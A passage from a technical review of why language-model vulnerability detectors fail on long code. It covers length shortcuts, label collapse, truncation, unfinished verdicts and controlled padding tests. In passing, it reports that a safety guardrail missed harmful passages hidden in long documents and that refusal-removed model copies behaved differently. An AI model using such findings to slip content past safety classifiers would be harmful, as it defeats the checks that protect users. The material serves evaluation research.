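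Zhao and colleagues suggest that the checks added in repairs may also cause false alarms. Repairs typically insert bounds checks, tests for null pointers and early exits, which a model may associate with dangerous surrounding code. Al Atiiq and colleagues concluded the reverse about Gemma-2-2b, in which certain attention heads seemed to treat boundary checks as signs of safety. The two studies examined different models, and neither isolated the effect of a check by adding one that does nothing.

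Cyber-JEV, the researchers' own system, uses a second training task to counter the reversals. Each training group contains a vulnerable function, usually its repaired version, and up to two unchanged functions from the same file. If *s*₀ is the score of the vulnerable function and *s*₁ to *s*ₘ are the scores of the others, training reduces

ln(e^(*s*₀) + e^(*s*₁) + … + e^(*s*ₘ)) − *s*₀,

which is small only when *s*₀ is well above the rest. Anything that raises all scores in a group equally, such as a project's coding style, cancels out. Length does not cancel, and because the vulnerable version is usually shorter than its repair, a preference for long code makes this quantity larger.

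Groups containing only the two versions of a function raised the share of correctly ranked pairs from 32.8% to 55.7%, more than the full groups did. The unchanged functions may have restored some of the length preference. When the researchers added only the repaired versions to the training data, length alone barely separated vulnerable from safe code (AUROC 0.508). When they added the unchanged functions too, length separated them slightly better (0.574).

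### Why longer code sometimes gets better results

Several studies report that classifiers do better on longer code, which seems to contradict the findings of more missed flaws and false alarms. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection*, fine-tuned four Llama models on five collections of C and C++ functions. They trained and tested separately on short functions (under 512 tokens) and long ones (512 to 1,024). Llama-3-8B had a higher F1 on the long functions in all five collections.

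But the long functions were also 2.2 to 2.8 times as likely to be vulnerable as the short ones in every collection except Devign, and that alone raises F1. The last column of this table corrects for that by giving the F1 Llama-3-8B would have on long functions, with the same recall and false positive rate, if vulnerable code were only as common among them as among the short ones. Figures are percentages, with the short functions first.

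| Collection | Share vulnerable | Recall | False positive rate | F1 | F1 on long functions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReVeal | 6.9 → 18.6 | 18.2 → 20.4 | 2.4 → 10.7 | 23.8 → 25.0 | 15 |
| Devign | 44.1 → 48.8 | 43.5 → 66.1 | 12.2 → 59.3 | 55.0 → 58.7 | 55 |
| Draper | 5.8 → 12.6 | 37.0 → 26.9 | 4.3 → 1.7 | 35.1 → 37.8 | 35 |
| BigVul | 4.5 → 12.3 | 81.1 → 100.0 | 0.6 → 1.2 | 83.5 → 96.3 | 88 |
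| DiverseVul | 3.9 → 10.8 | 5.0 → 44.8 | 0.8 → 33.8 | 8.0 → 19.3 | 9 |

After the correction, a clear gain remains only in BigVul. That result rests on 26 long vulnerable test functions, and any high score on BigVul is suspect because of stray spaces in its code. Bian and colleagues found these spaces at the ends of lines in 59% of the functions that security fixes had changed, but in only 2.3% of the others, and removed them before their own experiments. If the spaces remained in the data that Jiang and colleagues used, a model could have identified most of the vulnerable functions by their spacing.

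In Devign, the collection where the share of vulnerable code differs least between short and long functions, Llama-3-8B flagged about a quarter of the short functions as vulnerable and more than 60% of the long ones. Its accuracy dropped from 67.7% to 53.4%, but F1 does not show this decline because it went up. This is not a length shortcut, since the model for long functions never saw short ones in fine-tuning and so could not learn there that long code is more dangerous. That model also had less than a quarter as many training examples as the model for short functions.

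Jiang and colleagues suspected that the share of vulnerable code affected their results, so they ran a further experiment. They pooled the five collections, formed eight groups by length, each with 10,000 functions of which 20% were vulnerable, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on them. With the share held constant, F1 fell as functions got longer, but it changed more when the researchers varied the share of vulnerable code. Because they pooled the collections, the mix may differ between length groups, which could also have affected F1.

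*SoK* balanced every length group, and more frequent flagging could explain why F1 rose with length. On balanced data with recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, F1 equals 2*r*/(1 + *r* + *f*). A model with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 73% on short functions has an F1 of 0.63. If both rates are 12 points higher on long functions, F1 rises to 0.66, even though the model separates vulnerable from safe code no better than it does on short functions.

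The averages in *SoK* fit this explanation. Mean F1 was 0.648 for C and 0.661 for C++, slightly below the 0.667 that a model would get by flagging everything. Recall on C functions, averaged over the main categories of flaw, was about 86%, which combined with the F1 for C implies a false positive rate of nearly 80%. Only flag rates for each length group could confirm the explanation, and the review does not report them.

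*VulnLLMEval* (Zibaeirad and Vieira, 2024) found a similar tendency to flag code when it tested ten open models on 307 pieces of vulnerable Linux kernel code and their repaired versions. The models generally called both versions vulnerable. Length can hardly be the reason, because the vulnerable pieces averaged 202 lines and the repaired ones 209. Accuracy on vulnerable code alone is a poor measure of the effect of length in such a test, because a model that flags nearly everything scores well at any length.

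In tests by Bayer and colleagues and by Ahmed and colleagues, prompted models missed more flaws in longer code. A tendency to flag long code would have had the opposite effect. All the clear demonstrations that classifiers treat length as a sign of danger come from small models fine-tuned on data in which long functions are more often vulnerable.

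## Why some classifiers give almost every input the same label

A classifier's bias toward "safe" or "vulnerable" can become so strong that its answer hardly depends on the code. In this failure, called label collapse, the classifier labels almost everything safe or almost everything vulnerable. Label collapse also happens on single functions of ordinary length, where its effect on the usual scores is easiest to see.

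### One verdict for both versions

Cichoń and Dmitruk tested 68 models on 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions, each consisting of a vulnerable version and its fixed version. They accessed seven of the models through a provider's interface, and the other 61 were open models with 1.5 to 36 billion parameters. Each model judged the two versions separately, so there were four possible outcomes: it flags only the vulnerable version (correct), flags both, flags neither, or flags only the fixed version (reversed). The table shows the percentage of pairs with each outcome for eight of the models.

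| Model | Correct | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Net score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4 | 53.0 | 17.9 | 3.7 | 21.7 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7 | 53.3 | 27.1 | 1.9 | 15.8 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7 | 44.3 | 23.7 | 11.2 | 9.5 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1 | 81.9 | 5.1 | 1.9 | 9.2 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2 | 41.1 | 45.3 | 3.4 | 6.8 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.2 | 67.4 | 18.8 | 5.6 | 2.6 | 0.61 |
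| OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B | 2.2 | 1.2 | 95.2 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.06 |
| DeepHat-V1-7B | 0.5 | 99.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.67 |

GPT-5.2 flagged both versions in 82% of pairs. Qwen3-Coder cleared both in 45% of pairs, and in up to 73% on the study's other benchmarks. A quarter of the 61 open models flagged both versions in more than 80% of pairs, and six cleared both in more than half. DeepHat, a model tuned for security work, flagged nearly everything.

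Cichoń and Dmitruk compare each model with a null model that ignores the code and flags any function with a fixed probability *p*. The null model flags both versions with probability *p*² and clears both with probability (1 − *p*)². It gets the pair right with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and reverses it with the same probability. A coin toss (*p* = 0.5) therefore gets 25% of pairs right, a higher share than 65 of the 68 models achieved, so the share of correct pairs can't be the measure of skill.

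The net score, the share of correct pairs minus the share of reversed ones, solves this problem because it is zero for the null model at every *p*. Qwen3-8B got more pairs right than Claude Opus 4.8 but has a lower net score because it reversed nearly six times as many. When every answer is readable, the net score equals recall minus the false positive rate, because pairs with both versions flagged add equally to both rates and cancel out.

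For 37 of the 68 models, the 95% interval of the net score included zero. Their flag rates ranged from 3% to 100%, so a model can flag half of all functions, rather than nearly all or none, and still be unable to tell a flaw from its repair. Thirty models scored reliably above zero, by 3 to 22 points, and one scored below it.

These 37 models were not answering at random, however. The null model answers independently for the two versions, but 64 of the 68 models gave both versions the same answer significantly more often than independence predicts. Three of the other four flagged everything, so they could not be tested. GPT-5.2 flagged 88% of all functions, and a null model with that rate would give different answers in 20.6% of pairs, with 10.3% correct and 10.3% reversed. GPT-5.2 gave different answers in 13.0%, with 11.1% correct and 1.9% reversed. Its positive net score therefore comes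 almost entirely from making fewer reversals than the null model, since it got barely more pairs right.

Cichoń and Dmitruk conclude that the text shared by both versions determines the verdict. The test itself may partly explain this result, since some functions can't be judged in isolation and a repaired function may contain a second, unrecorded flaw. The researchers did not measure how well people do on the same pairs, and they used only one prompt, which described the model as a security vulnerability analyst. A different prompt could change the flag rates.

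### Why F1 hides the collapse

On balanced data, the null model has a recall of *p* and a precision of one half, which gives an F1 of 2*p*/(1 + 2*p*). This is 0.17 if the model flags a tenth of the functions, 0.50 if it flags half, and 0.67 if it flags all of them. In the table, DeepHat therefore has the same F1 as Grok 4.3, although its net score is 0.3 points and Grok's is 21.7. Cichoń and Dmitruk also cite an earlier comparison of detection methods in which labeling every input vulnerable gave the highest F1.

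Training can make a classifier give every input the same label even as its F1 improves. In *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 70,700 artificial C and C++ samples. They tested it on the OWASP Benchmark, which has 2,740 Java test cases, 1,325 of them safe. Before fine-tuning, the model flagged 83.0% of the vulnerable cases and 76.3% of the safe ones. After two passes through the training data, it flagged every case, but its F1 rose from 0.65 to 0.68.

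Lira and colleagues tested only vulnerable functions, so a program that always prints "vulnerable" would get an F1 of 1 on their test. They recommend Gemini 3 Flash for C partly because its F1 was at least 0.978. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) warns that even when a test includes safe code, smaller models may outscore stronger ones by over-predicting vulnerabilities.

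### The favoured label can flip

A collapsed model does not always prefer the same label. On the OWASP Benchmark, Qwen3-8B's behaviour before fine-tuning depended on the type of weakness.

| Weakness | Cases | Vulnerable cases flagged | Safe cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 251 | 100% | 100% |
| SQL injection | 504 | 99.3% | 99.1% |
| Weak encryption | 246 | 89.2% | 53.4% |
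| Weak random numbers | 493 | 61.0% | 60.7% |
| Trust boundary violation | 126 | 25.3% | 25.6% |
| Insecure cookie | 67 | 8.3% | 0.0% |

The model flagged every command-injection case and almost no insecure-cookie case. Its overall flag rate of about 80% averages over these two extremes. For weak random numbers, it flagged about 61% of both vulnerable and safe cases, so its labels were uninformative even though they varied. It clearly separated vulnerable from safe cases only for weak encryption.

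Chen, Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to surface cues. Code that builds a database query or runs a system command resembles textbook examples of an attack, while a cookie without its security setting does not. Fine-tuning on a smaller set of about 3,100 samples then raised the flag rate for insecure cookies to 97.2% of the vulnerable cases and 80.7% of the safe ones. The training data contained no examples of that weakness, so the model seems to have learned only to label code vulnerable more readily.

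Changing the examples in a prompt can flip the label without any training. In *On the Difficulty of Selecting Few-Shot Examples for Effective LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, Hannan, Ni and colleagues (2025) put 20 labelled programs in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's prompt before the one it had to classify. They chose these examples at random, by similarity to the program being classified, or from programs the model had previously got wrong. The table gives recall on test sets that are half vulnerable and half safe.

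| Test set | No examples | Random examples | Similar examples | Past mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeVul | 0.2% | 23.2% | 6.0% | 100% |
| DiverseVul | 0.0% | 30.3% | 75.9% | 100% |
| SVEN, C and C++ | 0.0% | 42.2% | 4.0% | 100% |
| SVEN, Python | 42.6% | 43.2% | 71.6% | 100% |

With past mistakes as examples, accuracy was 50% on all four sets, so the model flagged every safe program too. On the three sets of C and C++ code, it went from clearing practically everything to flagging everything. A likely reason is that a model that clears everything makes mistakes only on vulnerable programs. At least the first examples chosen this way must then have the answer "YES", and the model may repeat that answer for every new program.

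Prompt length can't explain the flip, because adding 20 random examples also made the prompt much longer but left recall on PrimeVul at 23.2%. The direction of the method's effect varies by model. On DiverseVul, it lowered Gemma-3-4B's recall from 34.0% to 6.1%. GPT-5-mini did not collapse under any of the methods.

The form of the question also matters. When Cichoń and Dmitruk asked Qwen3-4B for a written verdict, it flagged 45% of the vulnerable functions. When they compared the model's scores for "yes" and "no" immediately after the question, "yes" scored higher for 92% of them. The model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, so either the reasoning or the wording could explain the difference.

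Some of the open models were copies modified to remove the internal signal that makes a model refuse requests. In Qwen3-8B, this change lowered the flag rate from 57% to 43% but left the net score at about 12 points, so the preferred label and the ability to tell flawed code from repaired code can change separately. In gpt-oss-20b, the same kind of change affected both, and the modified model wrote "vulnerable" for both versions in 99% of pairs. But other language models that read its full analyses disagreed with its verdict line about a third of the time, and by their reading it got 16 to 18% of pairs right instead of 0.6%. Much of the collapse was therefore in the verdict line, and the model still distinguished some flaws from their repairs in its analyses.

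### Differences that a single threshold can't use

A model's internal activity often contains more information about a fix than its verdicts do. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal numbers, to recognise vulnerable functions, then tested whether it scored the vulnerable version of a function higher than the repaired one. On 564 pairs whose versions differed in length by less than 5%, the probe ranked 78% correctly for the median model, compared with 64% for a classifier based on word frequencies. On 125 pairs in which the repair had removed code, it ranked only 55% correctly. The probe seems to pick up a useful signal, the kind of code that repairs add, rather than the flaw itself.

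Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* why such information may not lead to correct labels. They studied eight open models on 1,618 pairs of C functions, each pair containing a vulnerable function and its repaired version. For each model, they averaged the activations for the vulnerable functions and for the repaired ones, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. In 87 to 88% of held-out pairs, the vulnerable version lay further along this direction than its repair. But when a probe labelled functions one at a time, the best AUROC was only about 0.65. Controlling for code length hardly changed that figure.

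An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose the two versions of one function score +3.1 and +2.9, and those of another score −1.9 and −2.1. The vulnerable version scores higher each time, so the classifier ranks each pair correctly. But with the threshold at zero, it flags both versions of the first function and clears both versions of the second, because the scores differ far more between functions than between a flawed version and its repair. This would produce the repeated answers that Cichoń and Dmitruk observed.

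Melo and colleagues add that their direction may partly capture what a code change looks like, whether or not the change concerns security. They used simple probes on models of at most 15 billion parameters, so a larger model, or one that reasons at length, may be able to use information the probes could not.

### How length can cause collapse

Length can shift the logit margins of all inputs in the same direction, and it can narrow the gap between the mean margins of vulnerable and safe inputs. Suppose the margins in each group follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1, and half the inputs are vulnerable. For short code, let the mean margin be +1.0 for vulnerable inputs and −1.5 for safe ones. For long code, let the means be −1.5 and −2.0. The middle rows of the table show what each change would do alone.

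| | Mean, vulnerable | Mean, safe | Recall | False positive rate | Flag rate | Accuracy at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short code | +1.0 | −1.5 | 84% | 7% | 45% | 89% |
| Shift only | −0.5 | −3.0 | 31% | 0.1% | 16% | 89% |
| Narrower gap only | 0.0 | −0.5 | 50% | 31% | 40% | 60% |
| Long code (both changes) | −1.5 | −2.0 | 7% | 2% | 4% | 60% |

Recall falls from 84% to 7%, and the classifier labels about 96% of long inputs safe. The shift in scores causes this near-uniform labeling, and the narrower gap makes the scores less informative about which inputs are vulnerable. If only the shift had occurred, moving the threshold from 0 to −1.75 would restore the original 89% accuracy. With both changes, that threshold gives only about 60% because the two groups' scores mostly overlap. A shift in the other direction, to means of +2.0 and +1.5, would make the classifier flag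 98% of vulnerable inputs and 93% of safe ones.

Attention dilution could both narrow the gap between flawed and safe inputs and shift their scores. As the decisive tokens contribute less to the margin, the two kinds of input get more similar scores. The margin then depends mostly on what all long inputs share, such as ordinary surrounding code and the prompt's wording, and it drifts toward whatever value these produce. Dilution alone does not determine whether that value is positive or negative. A length shortcut mainly causes a shift, since it raises the scores of all functions of a given length by a similar amount.

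The clearest measured case of a classifier collapsing to one label as inputs get longer comes from text rather than code. Chen and colleagues' LongGuard test hid short harmful passages in encyclopedia articles. The guardrail ShieldGemma-9B caught 41.5% of unsafe inputs at 256 words, 21.5% at 1,024, 6.7% at 4,096 and none at 16,384. Over the same lengths, the share of safe inputs it labelled safe rose from 95.8% to 100%. All its answers to the longest inputs were readable, so it labelled every one of them safe rather than failing to answer.

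The context window may explain some of this. ShieldGemma-9B is based on Gemma 2, which has a context window of 8,192 tokens, and 16,384 English words exceed that. But the drop to 6.7% occurred at a length that fits, so most of the collapse happened before inputs exceeded the window. At 32,768 words, LlamaGuard4-12B flagged 7.3% of unsafe inputs and 1.4% of safe ones, which is close to the invented long case.

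Flag rates for code at different lengths can be calculated from the results of Bayer and colleagues. Half the programs in each of their length groups were faulty and half were correct, so the flag rate is the average of recall and the false positive rate. If the margins again follow normal distributions with a variance of 1, the two rates also imply a mean margin for each group.

| Model | Program length | Flag rate | Implied mean, faulty | Implied mean, correct |
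|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | Up to 100 lines | 31% | +0.23 | −1.98 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 101–400 lines | 7% | −1.15 | −2.17 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Up to 100 lines | 50% | +1.19 | −1.16 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 101–400 lines | 47% | +0.43 | −0.63 |

Mistral Large 3 labeled 93% of the longer programs free of the fault, which is close to collapse, while GPT-OSS 20B kept flagging about half. The implied gap between the mean margins for faulty and correct programs shrank by nearly the same amount in both models, from about 2.2 to 1.0 in Mistral Large 3 and from about 2.3 to 1.1 in GPT-OSS 20B. By this estimate, the two models lost a similar amount of information on longer programs, and Mistral Large 3's much lower recall comes from its shift toward "safe". Nobody measured these models' margins, so the means are only a way of expressing the error rates.

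Chen, Wang and colleagues lengthened the input in another way, by replacing Java source code with a text version of its syntax tree, which is about four times as long. Qwen3-8B flagged 76.3% of the safe cases as vulnerable when it read source code. When it read syntax trees, it flagged 99.9% of them, along with every vulnerable case. After the model was fine-tuned on the smaller set of C and C++ source code, the same switch lowered the share of safe cases flagged from 86.6% to 58.3%. The syntax trees were just as long as before, so length alone can't explain both results, and the change of format may also have had an effect.

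### Why "safe" may be the default

If a long input leaves a classifier with little usable information, its training largely determines which label it falls back on. When the input doesn't help a fine-tuned classifier predict the label, the score that best fits the training data is the logarithm of the odds that a function is vulnerable. In PrimeVul, 2.9% of functions are vulnerable, so this score is ln(0.029/0.971), or about −3.5, which strongly favors the label "safe". Results that Cichoń and Dmitruk quote from the original PrimeVul study fit this expectation. Its fine-tuned models with seven billion parameters labeled both versions of a function safe in 84 to 88% of pairs.

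A classifier that relies heavily on length may still default to one label. In the longest fifth of PrimeVul's training functions, the odds of a vulnerability are only about 1 to 10, or a log-odds score of −2.3. A classifier that used length alone would therefore call every function safe at the usual probability threshold of 0.5. It would flag long functions as a group only if developers lowered the threshold, as they often do when vulnerable code is rare.

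Prompted models have no such known proportion to default to. The best clue to their default label comes from Al Atiiq and colleagues' study of Gemma-2-2b, which they had not fine-tuned. Their theory of detection by absence is that the model answers "vulnerable" when it finds no signs of safety. This implies that a model deprived of information should label every input vulnerable.

Their interventions point the other way. They disabled parts of the model and counted how many of its previously correct answers survived.

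| Part disabled | Still correct, vulnerable functions | Still correct, safe functions |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 6 | 27.7% | 94.6% |
| Layer 7 | 19.3% | 63.1% |
| Layer 10 | 19.3% | 96.9% |
| Layer 11 | 6.0% | 64.9% |
| 20 neurons in layer 7 | 50.6% | 94.1% |
| One attention head in layer 0 | 61.5% | 95.1% |

In every row, the model lost far more of its correct "vulnerable" answers than of its correct "safe" ones. The last row is the hardest to reconcile with detection by absence, because the head switched off there is one of the five that Al Atiiq and colleagues identify as safety detectors. If the model treated inactivity in this head as evidence of a vulnerability, switching it off should have produced false alarms on safe functions. Instead, the model labeled as safe more than a third of the vulnerable functions it had previously flagged.

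The researchers say in one place that the model defaults to "vulnerable" when it detects no familiar safety pattern, and in another that its default state is "neutral or safe". Both descriptions could be true in different situations. A function without checks may still produce activity that later layers need to answer "vulnerable", and disabling a layer removes that activity along with the signs of safety. In another experiment, the researchers inserted the average activity for safe functions while the model processed vulnerable ones. At layer 14, this changed more than 45% of the answers, while a comparable effect in the opposite direction took a much stronger intervention.

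A simpler explanation is that the model tended to answer "safe" from the start. The percentages in the table imply that the test included 83 vulnerable and 222 safe functions. If the test used every function that the model had already classified correctly, out of 236 of each kind, then the model had labeled only 35% of the vulnerable functions and 6% of the safe ones as vulnerable. Many of its "vulnerable" answers may therefore have been close to the decision threshold, where almost any change to the input could flip them.

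The idea that a long input affects a classifier as these interventions did is conjecture, because Al Atiiq and colleagues did not vary length, and disabling a whole layer removes more than dilution does. The default label also differs between models. Llama-3.1-8B flagged both versions as vulnerable in 92% of Cichoń and Dmitruk's pairs, so it could well label everything vulnerable if long code deprived it of information.

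## How to tell which failure has occurred

When a model misses a flaw in a long file, the results look the same whether it never received the flawed line, ran out of tokens before giving a verdict, or read the whole file and answered "safe". The checks that separate these cases work best in a fixed order, because an early problem invalidates the later tests. For instance, padding a function with comments doesn't test attention if the comments push the flaw past the model's cut-off.

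### Code the model never received

Evertz and colleagues counted how many vulnerable functions in three collections exceed common input limits, using the tokenizer of CodeT5, a small code model.

| Collection | Over 512 tokens | Over 1,024 tokens | Over 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 41.7% | 21.2% | 7.9% |
| DiverseVul | 51.8% | 30.8% | 14.5% |
| PrimeVul | 64.9% | 43.2% | 22.6% |

The review gives the average share above 512 tokens as 49.3%, but the mean of the three collections is 52.8%. The choice of collection matters more than this discrepancy. Eight of the 15 vulnerability detection papers it reviewed used at least one model limited to 512 tokens or fewer. Across all topics, 24 of the 72 papers definitely or probably cut off some input, and only ten of those 24 discussed doing so.

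Truncating an input that is over the limit removes some code, but not necessarily the flaw. In the recorded vulnerability CVE-2014-2669, the line that causes an integer overflow lies outside a 512-token window, so a model with that limit can't detect it. When a fix shows where the flaw is, researchers can count how often truncation removes it. Bian and colleagues did this for PrimeVul's longest vulnerable functions and found that 79% of the fixes were in code that CodeBERT never receives.

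Fix pairs provide a quick test for truncation. If the whole fix lies past the cut-off, the model receives the same text twice and should give both versions the same score. PairRank, which counts ties as half, should then be 50%. On such pairs, a version of Bian and colleagues' classifier that read only the start of each function reached 48%. The full classifier, which read all the code, reached 63%, although its training also differed slightly.

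The token limit covers the instructions and sometimes the answer, as well as the code. In *Towards Behavior Tree-Guided Vulnerability Detection with Lightweight LLMs*, Basic and Giaretta (2026) ran a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model with a 4,096-token window shared by the prompt and the answer. All 260 of their longer Java samples fit as source code, but only 86 fit when converted into syntax trees. Even a 16,384-token window held only 222 of the trees.

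Enlarging the context window is a useful test for truncation. For source code, F1 was 0.56 at 4,096 tokens, 0.58 at 8,192 and 0.56 at 16,384. Every sample already fit in the smallest window, so no code had been cut off. The model's accuracy at that window was 50% on balanced data, so something other than truncation caused its errors. In general, if recall falls with length only among inputs that lose their flawed lines, truncation explains the drop. If recall also falls among inputs that fit whole, there is another cause.

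### Answers the model never finished

A model that reasons before answering can reach its output limit without giving a verdict. Longer code gives it more to reason about, so it may leave more answers unfinished, which can look like a loss of skill.

The output limit needed to get a verdict varies widely between models. Cichoń and Dmitruk cut GPT-5.2's missing verdicts from 19.3% to 0.6% by raising the limit from 1,024 tokens, the value in PrimeVul's published settings, to 4,096. DeepSeek-R1 still gave no verdict in 11.0% of its answers at 4,096 tokens, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached a limit of 32,768 tokens in 10% of its answers. A comparison that gives all three models 4,096 tokens would partly measure the length of their reasoning.

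Asking for more reasoning can make this worse. *SBVUL* (2026) asks models to point out suspect statements. Raising Qwen 3.8's reasoning effort from none to medium increased the time per function from 103 to 399 seconds and caused 26 timeouts. The share of vulnerable functions in which the model found a flawed statement stayed about the same, at 56% and 55%.

A missing verdict can also be a formatting problem. Ministral-3-8B put its verdict in bold type, so Cichoń and Dmitruk's program missed it for 14.1% of functions. A more tolerant program missed 0.5%. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) asked six models for a structured record of their reasoning. Five produced a well-formed record at least 97.2% of the time, but Nemotron failed in 25.4% of attempts. The length of the answer usually shows whether it was cut off at the output limit, which calls for a higher limit, or finished but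 could not be parsed, which calls for a better parser. Asking a second model to supply the missing verdict is risky. When Cichoń and Dmitruk gave 86 empty answers to Grok 4.3 to interpret, it read every one as "not vulnerable".

How researchers count unfinished answers can change their conclusions. Bayer and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B further on records of how programs go wrong, then let it reason for up to 8,192 tokens. The table compares this model with the original, which answered without extended reasoning. All figures are percentages.

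| | Correct programs | Faulty programs |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, unfinished answers counted as wrong | 90.7 | 49.4 |
| Original model, readable answers only | 91.2 | 50.8 |
| Trained model, unfinished answers counted as wrong | 78.0 | 67.3 |
| Trained model, readable answers only | 90.8 | 77.1 |

The trained model gave no readable verdict for 14.1% of correct programs and 12.7% of faulty ones. Counting these unfinished answers as wrong lowers accuracy from *a* to (1 − *u*)*a*, where *u* is the share of answers that are unfinished and *a* is the model's accuracy on the rest. The drop is *ua*, so accuracy falls more on the class the model classifies better, even when *u* is the same for both. Here it falls by 12.8 percentage points on correct programs and 9.8 on faulty ones.

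The change to the model lowered accuracy on correct programs by almost 13 points under the first way of counting, but by only 0.4 points under the second. Bayer and colleagues conclude from the second count that the model did not get worse at confirming correct code. But that count leaves out programs for which the trained model didn't finish its answer, and these may well be the hardest, so a range is safer. Accuracy on correct programs is 78.0% if every unfinished answer would have been wrong, and 92.1% if every one would have been right. For faulty programs, the range is 67.3% to 80.0%.

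The distortion grows with program length. Accuracy on correct programs dropped sharply at 201 to 400 lines for the models that reasoned first, and Bayer and colleagues attribute this to the models reaching their output limits. Without knowing that, a reader could mistake the drop for a rise in false alarms. Tripling the limit to 24,576 tokens raised the trained model's overall accuracy by only 1.8 points, and 10 to 14% of tasks still timed out.

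Treating a missing verdict as "no alarm" creates a different false impression. Suppose a classifier has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% on the answers it finishes, but leaves 20% unfinished. If missing verdicts count as "safe", recall falls to 64% and the false positive rate to 8%, so the classifier seems to answer "safe" more often. If they count as errors, recall is still 64% but the false positive rate rises to 28%, so the classifier seems worse at telling vulnerable code from safe code. Reporting missing verdicts as a third outcome, separately for vulnerable and safe code and for each range of lengths, avoids both false impressions.

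### Error rates at each length

Once the remaining inputs are complete and the answers are readable, the next step is to group the inputs by length and calculate recall and safe recall (the share of safe code labelled safe) for each group, because overall accuracy can hide a failure. In this invented example, each length group has 50 vulnerable functions and 950 safe ones.

| Length | Vulnerable functions flagged | Safe functions flagged | Accuracy | Recall | Safe recall |
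|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 40 of 50 | 76 of 950 | 91.4% | 80% | 92% |
| Medium | 25 of 50 | 57 of 950 | 91.8% | 50% | 94% |
| Long | 8 of 50 | 38 of 950 | 92.0% | 16% | 96% |

Accuracy rises slightly while recall falls from 80% to 16%. The classifier misses 32 more vulnerable functions in the long group than in the short one, but it also raises 38 fewer false alarms. Because there are 19 safe functions for every vulnerable one, a small drop in the false alarm rate is enough to offset the much larger drop in recall.

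Giving both classes equal weight makes the problem visible. This doesn't require discarding any functions, because accuracy with equal shares is the average of recall and safe recall. It falls from 86% to 72% to 56%. The flag rate with equal shares, which is the average of recall and the false positive rate, falls from 44% to 28% to 10%. Equal shares also make flag rates comparable between groups. Otherwise, a group with more vulnerable code would have a higher flag rate even if the classifier behaved the same way.

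| Change as code gets longer | Flag rate with equal shares | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Recall falls, safe recall holds or rises | Falls | A drift toward "safe" |
| Recall holds or rises, safe recall falls | Rises | A drift toward "vulnerable", perhaps from a length shortcut |
| Both fall | Changes little | Lost information, with no strong drift |
| One nears 0% and the other 100% | Nears 0% or 100% | Label collapse |

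A drift toward one label can occur together with a loss of information, and these rates alone can't show how much each contributes.

The length groups should also have a similar mix of flaws. Among Bayer and colleagues' programs of more than 100 lines, GPT-OSS 20B confirmed 97.5% of those without data races but only 45.0% of those that never reach their error function. Over all lengths, it confirmed 94.0% and 82.5%, respectively. The model would look much worse on a length group with many programs of the second kind than on one with few.

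Recall estimates from small groups are imprecise. If a group has 50 vulnerable functions and a measured recall of 50%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 14 points either way. Narrowing it to 5 points either way takes almost 400 vulnerable functions per group, more than most of the studies on length have in total.

### Controls that change one thing at a time

Even a clear trend across length groups may come from harder code rather than length, because each group contains different programs. Controlled tests avoid this problem by changing one thing about the same program. Each test should include both the vulnerable and the fixed version of the program, because a test on vulnerable code alone can't distinguish better detection from more frequent flagging.

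The first test is to add harmless text, such as comments, to both the flawed program and its repaired version. If both scores rise, the classifier treats length, or the added text, as a sign of danger, as Bian and colleagues' fine-tuned models did. If both scores fall, length pushes the classifier toward "safe". If the scores move closer together, the padding makes the flaw harder to distinguish from its repair. If nothing changes although the classifier does worse on naturally long programs, the cause is probably something those programs contain. Repeating the test with unrelated working functions instead of comments shows whether other code distracts the classifier. If this has no effect either, complexity is the most likely cause.

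The result can depend heavily on the filler. In Bian and colleagues' equal-length test, the share of pairs that CodeBERT ranked correctly ranged from 28% with hyphens to 83% with real comments. It was 71% with unused variables and 51% with comments written by a language model. A researcher who had tried only one filler could have concluded that the model recognises most flaws or very few. Testing several amounts of padding is also better than testing one, since a real effect of length should grow with the amount of filler. Bian and colleagues used six amounts, from none to twice the length that the fix had added, and kept every padded function within CodeBERT's input limit.

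Padding makes the input longer and reduces the share of it that matters. Repeating the decisive passage keeps that share constant, as LongGuard did with harmful prose. In code, the flaw may be a missing check, which leaves no passage to copy, so the whole vulnerable function is repeated under new names until the file is as long as the padded one. If recall falls with padding but holds with repetition, dilution or distraction is the likely cause. If it falls equally in both, length itself is the better explanation. The repaired function also needs to be repeated, because the classifier might flag repetition itself.

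The next control moves the vulnerable function through a file without changing the other code or the total length. In C, functions can appear in almost any order if they are declared at the top of the file. If recall depends on position, as Sovrano and colleagues found for files of 16,000 characters or more, the amount of surrounding code can't be the whole explanation. Repeating the test with early code that handles no outside input would help show whether the classifier has learned where flaws usually occur or stops at the first suspicious line.

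The last control compares the vulnerable and repaired versions at equal length. If the classifier gives the repaired version a higher vulnerability score at natural length but the vulnerable version a higher score at equal length, the difference in length was masking a distinction the classifier can make. If it does no better than chance at equal length, correcting for length won't help. Selecting pairs of nearly equal length avoids filler, but it favours small fixes, which may be harder to recognise.

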